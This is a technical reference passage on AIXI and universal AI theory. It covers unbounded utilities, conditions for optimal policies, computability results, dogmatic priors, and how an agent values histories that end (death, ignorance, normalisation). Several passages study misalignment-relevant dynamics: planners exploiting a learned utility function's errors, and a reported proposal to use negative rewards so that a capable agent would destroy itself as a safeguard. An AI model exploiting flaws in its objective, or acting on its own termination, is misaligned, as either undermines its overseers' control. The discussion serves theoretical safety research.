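In 2023 Beren Millidge argued that highly capable systems will have to learn their utility functions, because nobody can write one that works for every situation. His example is an agent meant to fill the universe with paperclips. If its utility function scores observations, the designer must know what such a universe looks like, and the agent will prefer staring at paperclips to looking away and making more. If the function scores the agent's internal model instead, an ontological crisis of the kind de Blanc described can break it, unless the designer can foresee how a superintelligence will represent the world.

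The first half of this argument applies only to functions of the latest observation, since a function of the whole history can also count paperclips that are out of sight. Millidge's conclusion still holds for designers who write the function by hand, because they face the same difficulty as with the flower bed. AIXI is a poor example of the agent he criticises, since it learns what earns reward.

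Millidge also concluded that people could correct a learned utility function by supplying more data, and that it would generalise about as well as the agent's other abilities if both use the same kind of neural network. A plan that exploited errors in the function would be fitted to noise, so he expected extreme optimisation to produce incoherent behaviour rather than the competent pursuit of an alien goal.

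Critics replied that optimal decisions are coherent under any utility function, including a badly learned one. AIXI, for example, could in theory be perfectly consistent in pursuing a reward that depends only on its sensors. They added that a planner searching for the plans that a learned utility function rates highest will favor plans that the function overrates. If the function badly overrates one plan in a million, a person comparing ten plans will almost never see one of these, but a planner comparing a billion will find about a thousand and is likely to choose one.

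## When expected utility is defined and a best policy exists

Whether the designer writes the utility function or the agent learns it, expected utility must be well defined and some policy must maximise it. Both conditions hold for the discounted return, but not for many other utility functions. AIXI is especially prone to this problem because it gives some weight to every computable environment, however extreme.

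### Why utility needs a bound

Suppose a designer scores each history by the number of diamonds the agent sees, with no upper limit. For every n there is an environment that shows the agent 2ⁿ diamonds whatever it does. Its program consists of some fixed instructions and the number n, which takes up at most about 2 log₂ n bits. If the fixed part takes 100 bits, the environment has a weight of at least 2^(−100)/n², so it adds at least

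2ⁿ · 2^(−100) / n²

to the expected number of diamonds. For n = 50 this is negligible, but from n = 114 on, every such environment adds more than 1. There are infinitely many of them, so the expectation is infinite. They also ignore the agent's actions, so it is infinite for every policy, and the agent has no basis for choosing.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proves a general version of this result. He assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a program can calculate a positive lower bound on this probability from the environment's code. He also assumes that the utility function is "computably unbounded", meaning that for any number, a program can find a finite percept sequence that guarantees a higher utility however the sequence continues. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined.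 If the utility function is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

The proof shows that no computable penalty on long programs is steep enough to avoid this, even one steeper than AIXI's. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs prints before it halts. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc turns each program that prints a number N into an environment that runs the program, searches for a percept sequence with a guaranteed utility of at least N, and outputs it. The penalty on these environments is a computable function of the program's position in the list, so B exceeds it infinitely often. Each time, some environment's utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1, and infinitely many such terms cannot have a finite sum.

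Experience does not help either, because for any history, some environments of this kind begin by reproducing it exactly, and conditioning on that history by Bayes' rule never lowers their probability.

De Blanc thinks his most questionable assumption is that utility depends only on percepts. He compares it to assuming that a person cares about her perception of her family rather than about her family. But defining utility on the world does not remove the convergence problem, because a short program can contain 2ⁿ diamonds that the agent never sees.

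A finite lifetime removes the need for a bound when utility is a function of histories, as in Heinisch's case, because there are then only finitely many histories and one of them must have the highest utility. Mennen's agent still needs a bound, because infinitely many programs can produce the same percepts while containing ever more diamonds.

### Infinite utilities

Heinisch also proposed allowing infinite utilities, and suggested representing them in the Levi-Civita field. This extension of the real numbers includes a positive infinitesimal d, which is smaller than every positive real number, and its infinite reciprocal 1/d. A computer can approximate such numbers by short sums like 3/d + 5 − 2d. In one of her examples, a man assigns infinite negative utility to every moment when he is not alive, so he would accept any finite amount of suffering to stay alive.

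The proposal works when there are finitely many histories. If one action yields an infinite utility of 1/d with probability 0.5 and another yields it with probability 0.4, the expected utilities are 0.5/d and 0.4/d, and the agent takes the first action. But finite amounts then matter only when the infinite parts are equal, so raising the probability of 1/d by 10⁻³⁰ outweighs a certain gain of a billion. Such preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.

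Heinisch hoped that these numbers would also allow infinitely many percepts, but that requires infinite sums, for which the proposal fails. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no value in the Levi-Civita field. Any infinite number L exceeds all the partial sums, but so does L − 1, so the partial sums have no least upper bound. Even 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … does not converge to 1 in the usual sense, because the remaining gap is always larger than d. This sum would converge only under a weaker definition of a limit, and de Blanc's sums would still diverge.

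A bound on utility is simpler, but it changes the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the designer scores n diamonds as n/(n + 100). A certain 100 diamonds then scores 0.5, while an even chance of 1,000 or nothing scores about 0.45, so the agent takes the certain 100. An agent that counted diamonds would take the gamble, because it yields 500 on average. Any bound changes the agent's attitude to risk in some such way, because extra diamonds add little utility near the bound.

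### The agent that always waits

Even when utility is bounded, there may be no best policy, as in Lattimore and Hutter's undiscounted environment described earlier. In a version with a utility function, an agent has a button that it can press once. Its utility is 1 − 1/t if it presses the button at step t and 0 if it never does, so pressing one step later is always better. By waiting longer, the agent can bring its expected utility as close to 1 as we like, but no policy reaches 1, even one that chooses the step at random, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

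Mennen gave this example in 2012, and Wyeth and Hutter also use a version of it. Mennen pointed out that an agent that recalculates at every step does as badly as possible. Pressing at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, while waiting leaves options with values arbitrarily close to 1. The agent therefore waits at every step and ends up with 0.

The problem comes from a jump in the utility function. The later the agent presses the button, the longer its history matches the one in which it never presses. Utility approaches 1 as the press is delayed, but never pressing has utility 0. A continuous utility function has no such jumps. If we give never pressing a utility of 1 instead, the function becomes continuous and the best policy is never to press the button. Continuity thus ensures that a best policy exists, but that policy may not be what the designer wanted.

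### Why continuity is enough

The existence proof that Wyeth and Hutter outline relies on the space of histories being compact. The space is compact because the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step.

If u is continuous, then for every ε > 0 there is a number n such that any two histories that agree for n steps differ in utility by at most ε. If this were false for some ε, then for every n there would be two histories that agree for n steps but differ in utility by more than ε. Infinitely many of these pairs would share the same first step, infinitely many of those would share the same second step, and so on. These shared steps would form an infinite history at which u is not continuous, contrary to the assumption.

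So two policies that act alike for n steps differ in value by at most ε. There is a list of policies whose values approach the highest possible value. Infinitely many of them agree on the first action, infinitely many of those agree on what to do after every possible first percept, and so on. These shared choices define a policy π. For every n, some policies arbitrarily far down the list act like π for n steps, so the value of π is within ε of theirs. This holds for every ε, so π attains the highest value.

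The argument also covers histories that end, provided that ending very late makes little difference to the utility. Wyeth and Hutter's definition of continuity includes this condition. They add that the definition corresponds to a topology generated by the sets of all histories with a common beginning. This is a mistake, because only constant functions are continuous in that topology, but it doesn't affect the proof, which needs only the definition, and the definition is sound.

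Continuity also implies that utility is bounded, so this doesn't need to be a separate assumption. For ε = 1 and the corresponding n, any two continuations of the same length-n history have utilities that differ by at most 1. There are finitely many histories of length n, so utility is bounded overall. This depends on having finitely many percepts. If a percept could be any natural number, a utility function that returned the first percept would be continuous but unbounded.

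### Goals that continuity excludes

A continuous utility function cannot express a goal that stays completely undecided no matter how long the history is. One example is "water the flower bed infinitely often", because after a million steps the robot can still succeed or fail, whatever it has done so far. Another is the long-run average reward, because the first million rewards have no effect on it.

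Such goals can lead to endless waiting. Suppose the robot can try only once to repair a pump. An attempt at step t succeeds with probability 1 − 1/t, and a repaired pump waters the bed forever. If the robot's utility is 1 when the bed gets water infinitely often and 0 otherwise, it faces the same choice as the agent with the button.

Continuity is sufficient for a best policy but not necessary. In the earlier lamp example, utility is 1 if the lamp stays lit forever and 0 otherwise. Histories in which the lamp goes out later and later all have utility 0, but the history they approach has utility 1. Utility jumps upward at the limit, so the limit is at least as good as the histories that approach it, and a similar existence proof still works. A best policy therefore exists for goals of the form "this never happens", but may not exist for goals of the form "this happens eventually".

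If there is no best policy, Mennen suggests choosing a small ε at the start, picking any policy whose expected utility is within ε of the supremum, and following it forever. Such a policy always exists if the utility function is bounded. With ε = 0.01, the agent could plan to press the button at step 101. It must keep to this plan, because if it chose again at step 101, it might pick a policy that presses at step 1,000, and it could keep postponing forever.

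The guarantee also concerns only the average over all histories. If utility lies between 0 and 1 and a history has a probability of 0.001, even the worst behaviour after it lowers expected utility by at most 0.001. Leike and Hutter use a stricter definition, which requires the policy to be within ε of the best after every history. A rule to press as soon as 1/t is less than 0.01 also satisfies this definition.

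### What a program can approximate

Even when a best policy exists, there may be no program that finds it. The arithmetical hierarchy classifies such problems by how far they lie beyond ordinary computation. A number is computable if a program can calculate it to any desired accuracy. It is limit computable if a program can produce estimates that approach it, even if there is no way to compute how close each estimate is. Above this level, a program needs an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem.

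Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable, since otherwise no real program could approximate it. They obtain the following upper limits on the difficulty of finding a policy:

| Agent | Best policy | Policy within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable | limit computable | computable |
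| AIXI | limit computable with a halting oracle | limit computable |
| Entropy-seeking or information-seeking, with a finite horizon | limit computable with a halting oracle | limit computable |

AIXI's value is limit computable because it is a fraction, and a program can approximate both the numerator and the denominator from below. The numerator sums discounted rewards weighted by probability, and the denominator contains the probability of the history so far. Both estimates only rise, but their ratio may rise and fall as it converges.

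Choosing the best action is harder because actions can tie. The estimates for two tied actions may overtake each other forever, so a program that always picks the leader may never settle. A program that switches only when another action leads by a fixed margin eventually stops switching. It may settle on a slightly worse action, but with small enough margins the total loss stays below ε.

Leike and Hutter state that AIXI is not limit computable, but the lower bounds they list for AIXI under the value function used here do not establish this. They do show that a best policy can fail to be limit computable for an agent that knows it is in a certain specially constructed environment. The result for AIXI comes from their earlier paper, which shows that even policies within ε of the best can fail to be limit computable. That result holds only for some reference computers and under an older definition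 of value, which counts only rewards in histories that never end. Under that definition, an agent would prefer a reward of 0.01 in an interaction that then continues forever without reward to a reward of 1 in an interaction that ends right afterwards.

AIXI is not computable for any reference computer. Leike and Hutter prove this by assuming that some program computes AIXI's actions. An environment could then run this program and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever after its first deviation. This environment is computable, so it has some weight w in AIXI's beliefs, and since it assigns probability 1 to every percept AIXI receives, its weight never falls. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so eventually it expects less than w from continuing. It would expect at least w from deviating, so it would deviate, which contradicts the assumption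 that the program computes its actions.

### Approximating other utilities from below

Part of this theory extends to other utility functions. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem on approximating a policy's value from below also covers the highest attainable value. The utility function u must be continuous, never negative and approximable from below, and a history that breaks off must score as much as its worst continuation, as it does with the Choquet integral.

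The proof uses the secured score, which is the lowest utility among all infinite continuations of a history. Suppose a history's secured score exceeds 0.7. A program that examines longer and longer continuations will eventually confirm this, because there are only finitely many of each length. At any time, the program can use the scores and probabilities it has confirmed so far to calculate a lower bound on the true value. Further confirmations can only raise this bound.

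Scoring broken-off histories by their worst continuation is essential here. Suppose a history scores 1 if it breaks off now and 0 if it continues. Whenever the program raises its lower bound on the probability of continuing, its estimate of the expected utility falls, so the estimates approach the value from above. The ordinary return can have the same problem if rewards may be negative.

The theorem does not yield a better way of choosing actions. If the estimate for going left has reached 0.6 and the estimate for going right has reached 0.5, the estimate for right may still overtake the one for left. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the existing construction of near-optimal agents needs only limit computability, so their stronger result does not directly improve that construction. The result may help with AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the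 programs it considers and relies on proofs about their value. Approximation from below can be used to show that AIXItl converges, depending on how strong its proof system is.

The theorem also needs both of its conditions on u. A program can approximate the utility function "the parcel arrives eventually" from below by changing its estimate from 0 to 1 when the parcel arrives, but the function is not continuous. "The lamp stays lit forever" fails both conditions. Wyeth and Hutter plan to study utility functions at higher levels of the hierarchy. In June 2026 Wyeth posted a link to *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, a journal article on the classification such a study would need.

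### The best policy under a bad prior

A policy can be best under the agent's beliefs and still perform terribly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, start from any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ as long as the agent does nothing, but gives it a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. They then give the agent the beliefs

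ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps a positive weight.

With ε = 0.01, the agent gives ν a probability of about 0.99 and ξ about 0.01. As long as it does nothing, both predict the same percepts, so these probabilities never change. If value lies between 0 and 1, doing anything else is worth less than 0.01, because the agent would get no reward in ν. The agent therefore does nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing. Even if acting would give the maximum reward at every step, the agent will never learn this.

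Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Such a prior also undermines the use of AIXI as a standard of intelligence, because an AIXI that has one can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure when the measure uses a different reference computer. For some reference computers, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter also construct a reference computer that makes every policy optimal for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. Every program on this computer begins with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's actions before the rest of the program receives them. Because the expected reward averages over all values of these bits, the agent's actions don't affect it. Leike and Hutter concede that this computer is unnatural, since even its shortest program is longer than m bits.

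The dogmatic prior is also an adversarial choice. On a computer without a special short instruction for ν, the program for ν would have to describe both the mixture and the forbidden deviations, so ν's weight could be very small. But nobody has found a principled way to choose the reference computer. For predicting a computable sequence, the choice changes the number of errors by at most a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may never test a false belief.

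Hutter had shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property in the class of environments AIXI considers. For any policy, they construct environments that give it high reward and other policies low reward.

Replacing rewards with another utility function does not generally solve the problem. If a robot values a moist flower bed, for example, the bed in ν could dry out permanently after the first deviation. A utility function that depends only on the agent's own actions, like the one Dewey used to reproduce a given policy, avoids the problem because no percept can lower its value.

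Extra exploration can overcome a bad prior. Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds a knowledge-seeking component to AIXI, and Leike and Hutter give a limit-computable version. Averaged over time, BayesExp's value approaches the best possible in every computable environment, including those with random events. To achieve this, the agent must sometimes take actions it believes are disastrous. If the true environment is ν, it loses all future reward the first time it does so.

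## What a hypothesis is worth once it stops predicting

Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts, so the agent also needs a value for histories that end. The original definition of AIXI for an endless lifetime did not let the agent keep the rewards collected so far, though that may seem the obvious rule.

### Iterative and recursive value

The original rule takes the total reward of each possible history of m steps, multiplies it by the probability of that history, adds up the results, and lets m grow. This is the iterative value function:

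lim (m → ∞) Σ ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) · (γ₁r₁ + … + γₘrₘ)

with the sum running over all percept sequences of length m. The recursive value function instead multiplies each single reward by the probability of receiving it:

Σₜ Σ ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) · γₜrₜ

with the inner sum running over all percept sequences of length t. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* traces the iterative version to minimax search, the method by which game programs look a number of moves ahead and score the positions they reach.

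The two functions agree when no probability is missing. Otherwise, the iterative function leaves out all rewards in any history that ends before step m, and as m grows, this eventually covers every history that ends. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, action 2 gives a reward of 2 but half the time ends the interaction before the reward arrives, and the discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that always takes action 2 reaches step m with probability (1/2)ᵐ, so its iterative value is 0, although its expected total discounted reward is 2/3.

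The earlier example, in which an agent prefers a reward of 0.01 to a reward of 1 because the interaction continues only after the smaller reward, comes from a proof by Leike and Hutter. The smaller reward can be as close to 0 as we like, so the agent may give up almost everything it could have collected. The recursive value function avoids this problem because it includes each reward when it arrives. In this section, "value" means recursive value unless stated otherwise.

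### The death interpretation

Under the recursive value function, an agent earns no more reward once its history ends. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret such an ending as the agent's death. The agent chooses each action in response to the latest percept, so it can't act again if the environment sends none. The probability of death after an action is then the amount by which the probabilities of all possible next percepts fall short of 1.

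One can also model death as a state that the agent never leaves. To convert the model with missing probability into this one, we add a new percept, "dead", with reward 0, assign it exactly the missing probability, and make it repeat forever once it appears. The new environment has no missing probability, and every policy keeps its value because the conversion only adds terms multiplied by a reward of 0. An agent with the recursive value function thus behaves as if death gave reward 0 forever, even though its designer never specified a reward for death.

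This hidden zero makes the agent sensitive to adding the same constant to all rewards. That change is normally harmless because it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, but a dead agent does not receive the constant. In the perilous environment, if action 1 gives reward r₁ and action 2 gives reward r₂, always taking action 1 has value r₁ and always taking action 2 has value r₂/3.

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
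|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 and 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 |

Lowering both rewards by 0.6 makes the agent take the risk, even though both are still positive. Once they are negative, an early end is attractive to the agent in itself.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove two general results for an agent that knows its environment. Death ends the interaction and is worth 0. If no reward is negative, as when rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than death, and the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once, provided that some other action has a positive value. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, no outcome is better than death, and if all of them are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever there is one, because anything else is worth less.

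"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" tentatively suggests using negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, and its designers would not have to define a forbidden behaviour in advance. The paper concedes that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that a relatively safe way for it to end its existence is hard to design.

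### What survival teaches the agent

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death from experience. This experience is one-sided because the agent never observes its own death.

Suppose an agent gives the perilous environment a probability of 99 percent and a safe copy, in which action 2 never ends the interaction, a probability of 1 percent. Someone makes it take action 2 ten times, and it survives. Each survival had probability 1 in the safe copy and 1/2 in the perilous environment, so the odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the perilous environment shrink by a factor of 1,024. The agent now gives the perilous environment a probability of about 9 percent and puts the risk of the next attempt at about 4 percent, although the risk is still 50 percent if it is in the perilous environment.

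Martin, Everitt and Hutter show that this happens in general. For any computable environment with a risk of death, the mixture also contains a safe copy, which rescales the percept probabilities so that they add up to 1. Every risk the agent survives shifts weight from the risky environment to the safe copy. They prove that along the agent's actual history, its estimate of the risk converges to zero whatever the true risk is. But an agent that faces the same risk at every step will almost certainly die eventually, so in that case the theorem describes the beliefs of a shrinking fraction of agents that are still alive.

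An agent that avoids danger does not become overconfident in this way. Left to itself, the agent in the example always takes action 1. Both hypotheses predict the same percepts for that action, so the odds stay at 99 to 1. Similarly, an AIXI agent that never jumps off a cliff can become certain that it will not die while still believing that a jump would kill it.

### Does missing probability mean death?

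Wyeth argues in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* that missing probability and death can each occur without the other.

A program may stop for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent's destruction. Wyeth notes that histories are most likely to end at points that have a short description. The moment of the agent's destruction may be easy to describe, but so are many harmless moments, such as the end of step 1,024.

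Conversely, AIXI may expect its body to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to end. The theory places AIXI outside the world it acts on, and nothing in the mixture refers to the machine it runs on. A program might therefore predict, with no missing probability, that the robot's camera shows black forever after something crushes the robot, or that the percepts continue normally but the robot's actions have no effect.

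These arguments don't affect the equivalence theorem, because it concerns only the value of a history that breaks off. But they undermine the claim that AIXI's missing probability is an estimate of the chance that something will destroy AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability and the chance of destruction tend to coincide.

The dispute may make no practical difference for the standard objective. If a crushed robot receives black images and a reward of 0 forever, AIXI gives this the same value as the history ending. With a general utility function, the designer has to score the endless black images and the ended history separately, and the two scores may differ.

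Wyeth prefers to interpret a program that stops as one that has only failed to predict what comes next. AIXI only has to believe that one of its programs computes what it sees, not that the world is one of those programs.

### The ignorance interpretation

If a program has only stopped predicting, the history continues in some way that the agent's beliefs leave open. To make this precise, Wyeth and Hutter start from the distribution P over finite and infinite histories described earlier, in which the probability of a finite history is its semimeasure loss. For any set S of infinite histories, they define

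ν(S) = P(S) + Σ P(x)

with the sum running over those finite histories x whose infinite continuations all lie in S. The missing probability thus counts towards S only if S contains every way in which the history could continue.

For the defective coin program described earlier, ν assigns 1/4 to the set of sequences that begin with 1, 1/4 to the set of sequences that begin with 0, and 1 to the set of all sequences. These numbers are lower bounds. The corresponding credal set contains every probability distribution p on infinite sequences with p(S) ≥ ν(S) for all S, so the probability that the sequence begins with 1 can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4.

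The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, extends the idea of an expectation to such bounds. For a utility function u that is never negative, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

where ν(u ≥ b) is the value that ν gives to the set of histories with a utility of at least b. For an ordinary probability distribution, this formula gives the usual expectation.

Suppose that sequences beginning with 1 have utility 0.6 and sequences beginning with 0 have utility 0.2. Every sequence has utility at least 0.2, so the range of b from 0 to 0.2 contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.6, only sequences beginning with 1 count, so this range contributes 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. The Choquet integral is therefore 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

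The lowest expectation over the credal set is also 3/4 × 0.2 + 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.3, reached when the missing half goes to the sequences that begin with 0. Wyeth and Hutter use a theorem of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler to show that this minimum equals the Choquet integral for all bounded utility functions. Wyeth pictures an adversary called Murphy, who may assign the missing probability at each history to any of its continuations and always picks the worst. An agent that maximises the Choquet integral therefore chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility.

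### Where the two interpretations agree

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the recursive value function equals the Choquet integral of the discounted return if there are finitely many possible rewards and the smallest is 0. As usual, the discounts must have a finite sum. The worst continuation of a broken-off history then gives reward 0 forever, so like death it adds nothing to the return.

AIXI's standard rewards meet these conditions, so the choice between the death and ignorance interpretations does not affect its behaviour. In the perilous environment, however, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Wyeth and Hutter note only that the Choquet integral for always taking action 2 is higher than 2/3, the policy's value under the death interpretation. The following calculations are this reference's own.

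Under the ignorance interpretation, the agent is sure of at least 1 at every step, because even the worst continuation pays that much. The discounts add up to 1, so this is worth 1 in total. If the agent always takes action 2, it earns an extra 1 at step t whenever the t-th percept arrives, which has probability (1/2)ᵗ. The total is

1 + (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 1 + 1/3 = 4/3

Another option is normalisation, which rescales the percept probabilities so that they add up to 1. The only percept that can follow action 2 has probability 1/2, and rescaling raises this to 1. The agent then expects a reward of 2 at every step, for a total of 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2.

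| How to treat the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative value | 1 | 0 |
| Death (recursive value) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance (Choquet integral) | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

The agent therefore takes action 1 if missing probability means death, and action 2 if it means ignorance or if the designer normalises. Under the ignorance interpretation, the agent assumes the worst continuation, but it is still bolder here than under the death interpretation because it rules out the possibility that the rewards stop.

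The Choquet integral also depends on which rewards the designer declares possible. If she adds 0 to the list, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0, and the value of always taking action 2 drops from 4/3 to 2/3. The agent then switches to action 1, even though the environment never gives that reward.

Under the ignorance interpretation, however, shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't change how the agent ranks policies. If the designer subtracts 3 from every possible reward, the worst reward also falls by 3, so the value of every policy falls by the same amount. If possible rewards range from −1 to 0, the agent counts every step after a history breaks off as −1, so it has no reason to seek such a history.

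### Utilities that only death can express

Under the death interpretation, the designer can give a history that breaks off any score, subject to continuity. The Choquet integral always uses the score of the history's worst continuation. Every Choquet value function is therefore also an expected utility under the death interpretation, with those scores for finite histories. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the converse is false.

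The Choquet integral of a utility function on infinite histories cannot always reproduce the values given by the death interpretation. Suppose the empty history has utility 0.5 and infinite histories have utilities from 0 to 1, and let f be a function whose Choquet integral matches the death interpretation for every belief. When a belief has no missing probability, the Choquet integral is an ordinary expectation, so f must agree with the original utilities on infinite histories. But when a belief loses all its probability at the start, the Choquet integral is the lowest value of f, which is 0, while the death interpretation gives 0.5.

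Negative rewards cause the same mismatch. If the possible rewards are −1 and 0, a dead agent keeps its current total, while the worst continuation subtracts 1 (before discounting) from that total at every later step.

### The agent's own actions in the worst case

Wyeth and Hutter define the worst continuation over whole histories, which include actions as well as percepts, so an agent's worst case can include actions it would never take.

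For example, a robot looks after a hedge for two days. Its utility is 1 if it leaves the hedge standing on both days and 0 if it cuts the hedge down. It plans not to cut, but with probability 1/2 its beliefs stop predicting after the first day. The Choquet integral then uses the worst continuation, in which the robot itself cuts the hedge down on the second day, so the harmless plan has a value of 1/2. The robot would prefer any plan that guaranteed a utility of 0.6 on the first day.

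If the designer instead held the policy fixed and took the worst case over percepts alone, the harmless plan would be worth 1. The score of a broken-off history would then depend on the policy as well as the history. This makes no difference to the discounted return, because rewards are part of the percepts and bad percepts alone can produce the worst case.

In the perilous environment, we could also keep the rule that action 2 gives a reward of 2. An agent that always takes action 2 would then receive 2 at every step even in the worst case, and its value would be 2, as under normalisation. The result depends on what we assume the agent knows about a history after its hypothesis has stopped predicting.

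### Should an ignorant agent assume the worst?

The credal set describes what the agent doesn't know, but it doesn't determine how the agent should choose. The best argument for the worst-case rule is that it guarantees a policy's expected utility is at least its Choquet integral, whichever distribution in the credal set is correct.

Infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory developed by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses such guarantees when the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. This can happen when other people or machines predict the agent's behaviour and respond to it. An average over false hypotheses may then mislead the agent badly. Wyeth and Hutter cite Appel and Kosoy's 2025 work on robust decision making as a recent use of imprecise probability in reinforcement learning.

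Wyeth reports that Kosoy has argued for pessimism, but Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for it. One reply to his post is that an agent cannot optimise the parts of the future it knows nothing about, so they will probably be worse than the parts it controls. This is a reason to expect average results there, which can be far better than the worst ones.

Wyeth also claims, without a full proof, that after a history with a short description, the universal mixture already gives a high probability to the worst continuation. This is because a short program can behave normally until that history has occurred, then always output the percept that most lowers the best guaranteed score. The argument requires that a program can compute the worst achievable utility after each history, and that this utility does not depend on the agent's actions.

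However, if a program can compute the best achievable utility in the same way, an equally short program produces the best continuation. Wyeth concludes that the mixture may act more like the Hurwicz rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. In the perilous environment, always taking action 2 has a worst case of 4/3 and a best case of 2, so weighting the two equally would give a value of 5/3.

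The worst-case rule allows a program to approximate many values from below. This makes the rule easier to study but does not show that the agent should be pessimistic. Wyeth and Hutter themselves write that ignorance does not inherently justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a philosophically justified normalisation instead.

### What normalisation gains

Solomonoff used and defended a normalised version of his universal distribution. It divides the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of these probabilities:

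ξ_norm(e | ha) = ξ(e | ha) / Σ ξ(e′ | ha)

with the sum running over all possible percepts e′. Programs that have stopped no longer affect the prediction, and the others keep their relative influence. For computable sources, this costs nothing in accuracy. In *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter states that the normalised distribution converges to the true probabilities with the same error bound as the original.

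The two versions can differ when only part of a sequence follows a rule. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary. The even bits are easy to predict, but there may be no computable distribution that describes the whole sequence, so Solomonoff's usual guarantee does not apply. They prove that the normalised distribution still comes to predict the even bits, and more generally any computable pattern of this kind.

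Their proof concerns the programs that violate the pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can recognise a program's first violation and stop the program there. The program then describes a finite string and marks where it ends. The total weight of such descriptions eventually becomes negligible compared with the weight of all programs that reproduce the actual sequence.

Without normalisation, the probability of the correct bit may fail to converge to 1 even though the probability of the wrong bit goes to 0, because the two probabilities can sum to less than 1. For certain sequences with repeated bits, their sum is below some fixed number less than 1 at infinitely many even positions.

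This supports Wyeth's view of the missing probability. Under the death interpretation, the predictor would keep assigning a substantial probability to the sequence ending, though it never ends. Under the ignorance interpretation, some programs have failed to predict the next bit, so it makes sense to rely on the others. This does not contradict the theorem that AIXI's estimated risk of death goes to zero, which assumes a computable environment.

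Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, point out that the 2011 proof relies on a result that its discoverers communicated privately, and say they could not find a public version. They also think that the failure without normalisation occurs for some versions of the universal distribution but not all.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove bounds on how fast the normalised distribution learns. If a program of k bits can recognise the pattern, the sum of the squared errors is at most of the order of k⁴ · 4ᵏ. If a k-bit program computes the entire sequence, the sum of the unsquared errors is about 0.69k plus a constant. For partial patterns, this unsquared sum can grow without limit, though slowly. The bound on squared errors is much smaller for classification, where the predictor sees an arbitrary input and has to give its label. If a k-bit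 program computes the labels within a fixed time limit, the sum of the squared errors is at most of the order of k³ · (log k)⁴.

These results concern sequences in which the universal distribution predicts every symbol. AIXI's mixture treats actions as inputs and does not predict them, so arbitrary actions alone do not cause this problem. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that when a distribution treats inputs this way, the total error for a computable classifier stays bounded. The problem could still arise within the percepts, for example if a camera shows images that no program can predict while the rewards depend on the images by a simple rule.

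We can also normalise in more than one way. Suppose hypothesis A predicts a 0 with certainty, and hypothesis B predicts a 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise stops. With equal weights, the mixture gives 0 a probability of 1/2 and 1 a probability of 1/4. Solomonoff's method rescales these to 2/3 and 1/3. If we instead normalise each hypothesis before mixing, both symbols have probability 1/2. Wyeth mentions the second method as perhaps more natural, and he and Hutter see no canonical choice.

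Any such method is risky for an agent if interactions can end. A normalised agent in the perilous environment always takes action 2 and expects a reward of 2. If the missing probability means death, it receives 2/3 on average, compared with 1 for the cautious policy. But if the interaction never ends and action 2 always yields 2, the cautious policy gets only half of the possible reward.

### A mixture with no missing probability

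Using only hypotheses that never stop predicting may avoid the question. In August 2026, Wyeth described a mixture of such hypotheses for sequence prediction in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, a post that has not been peer reviewed. He worked out the algorithm with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter.

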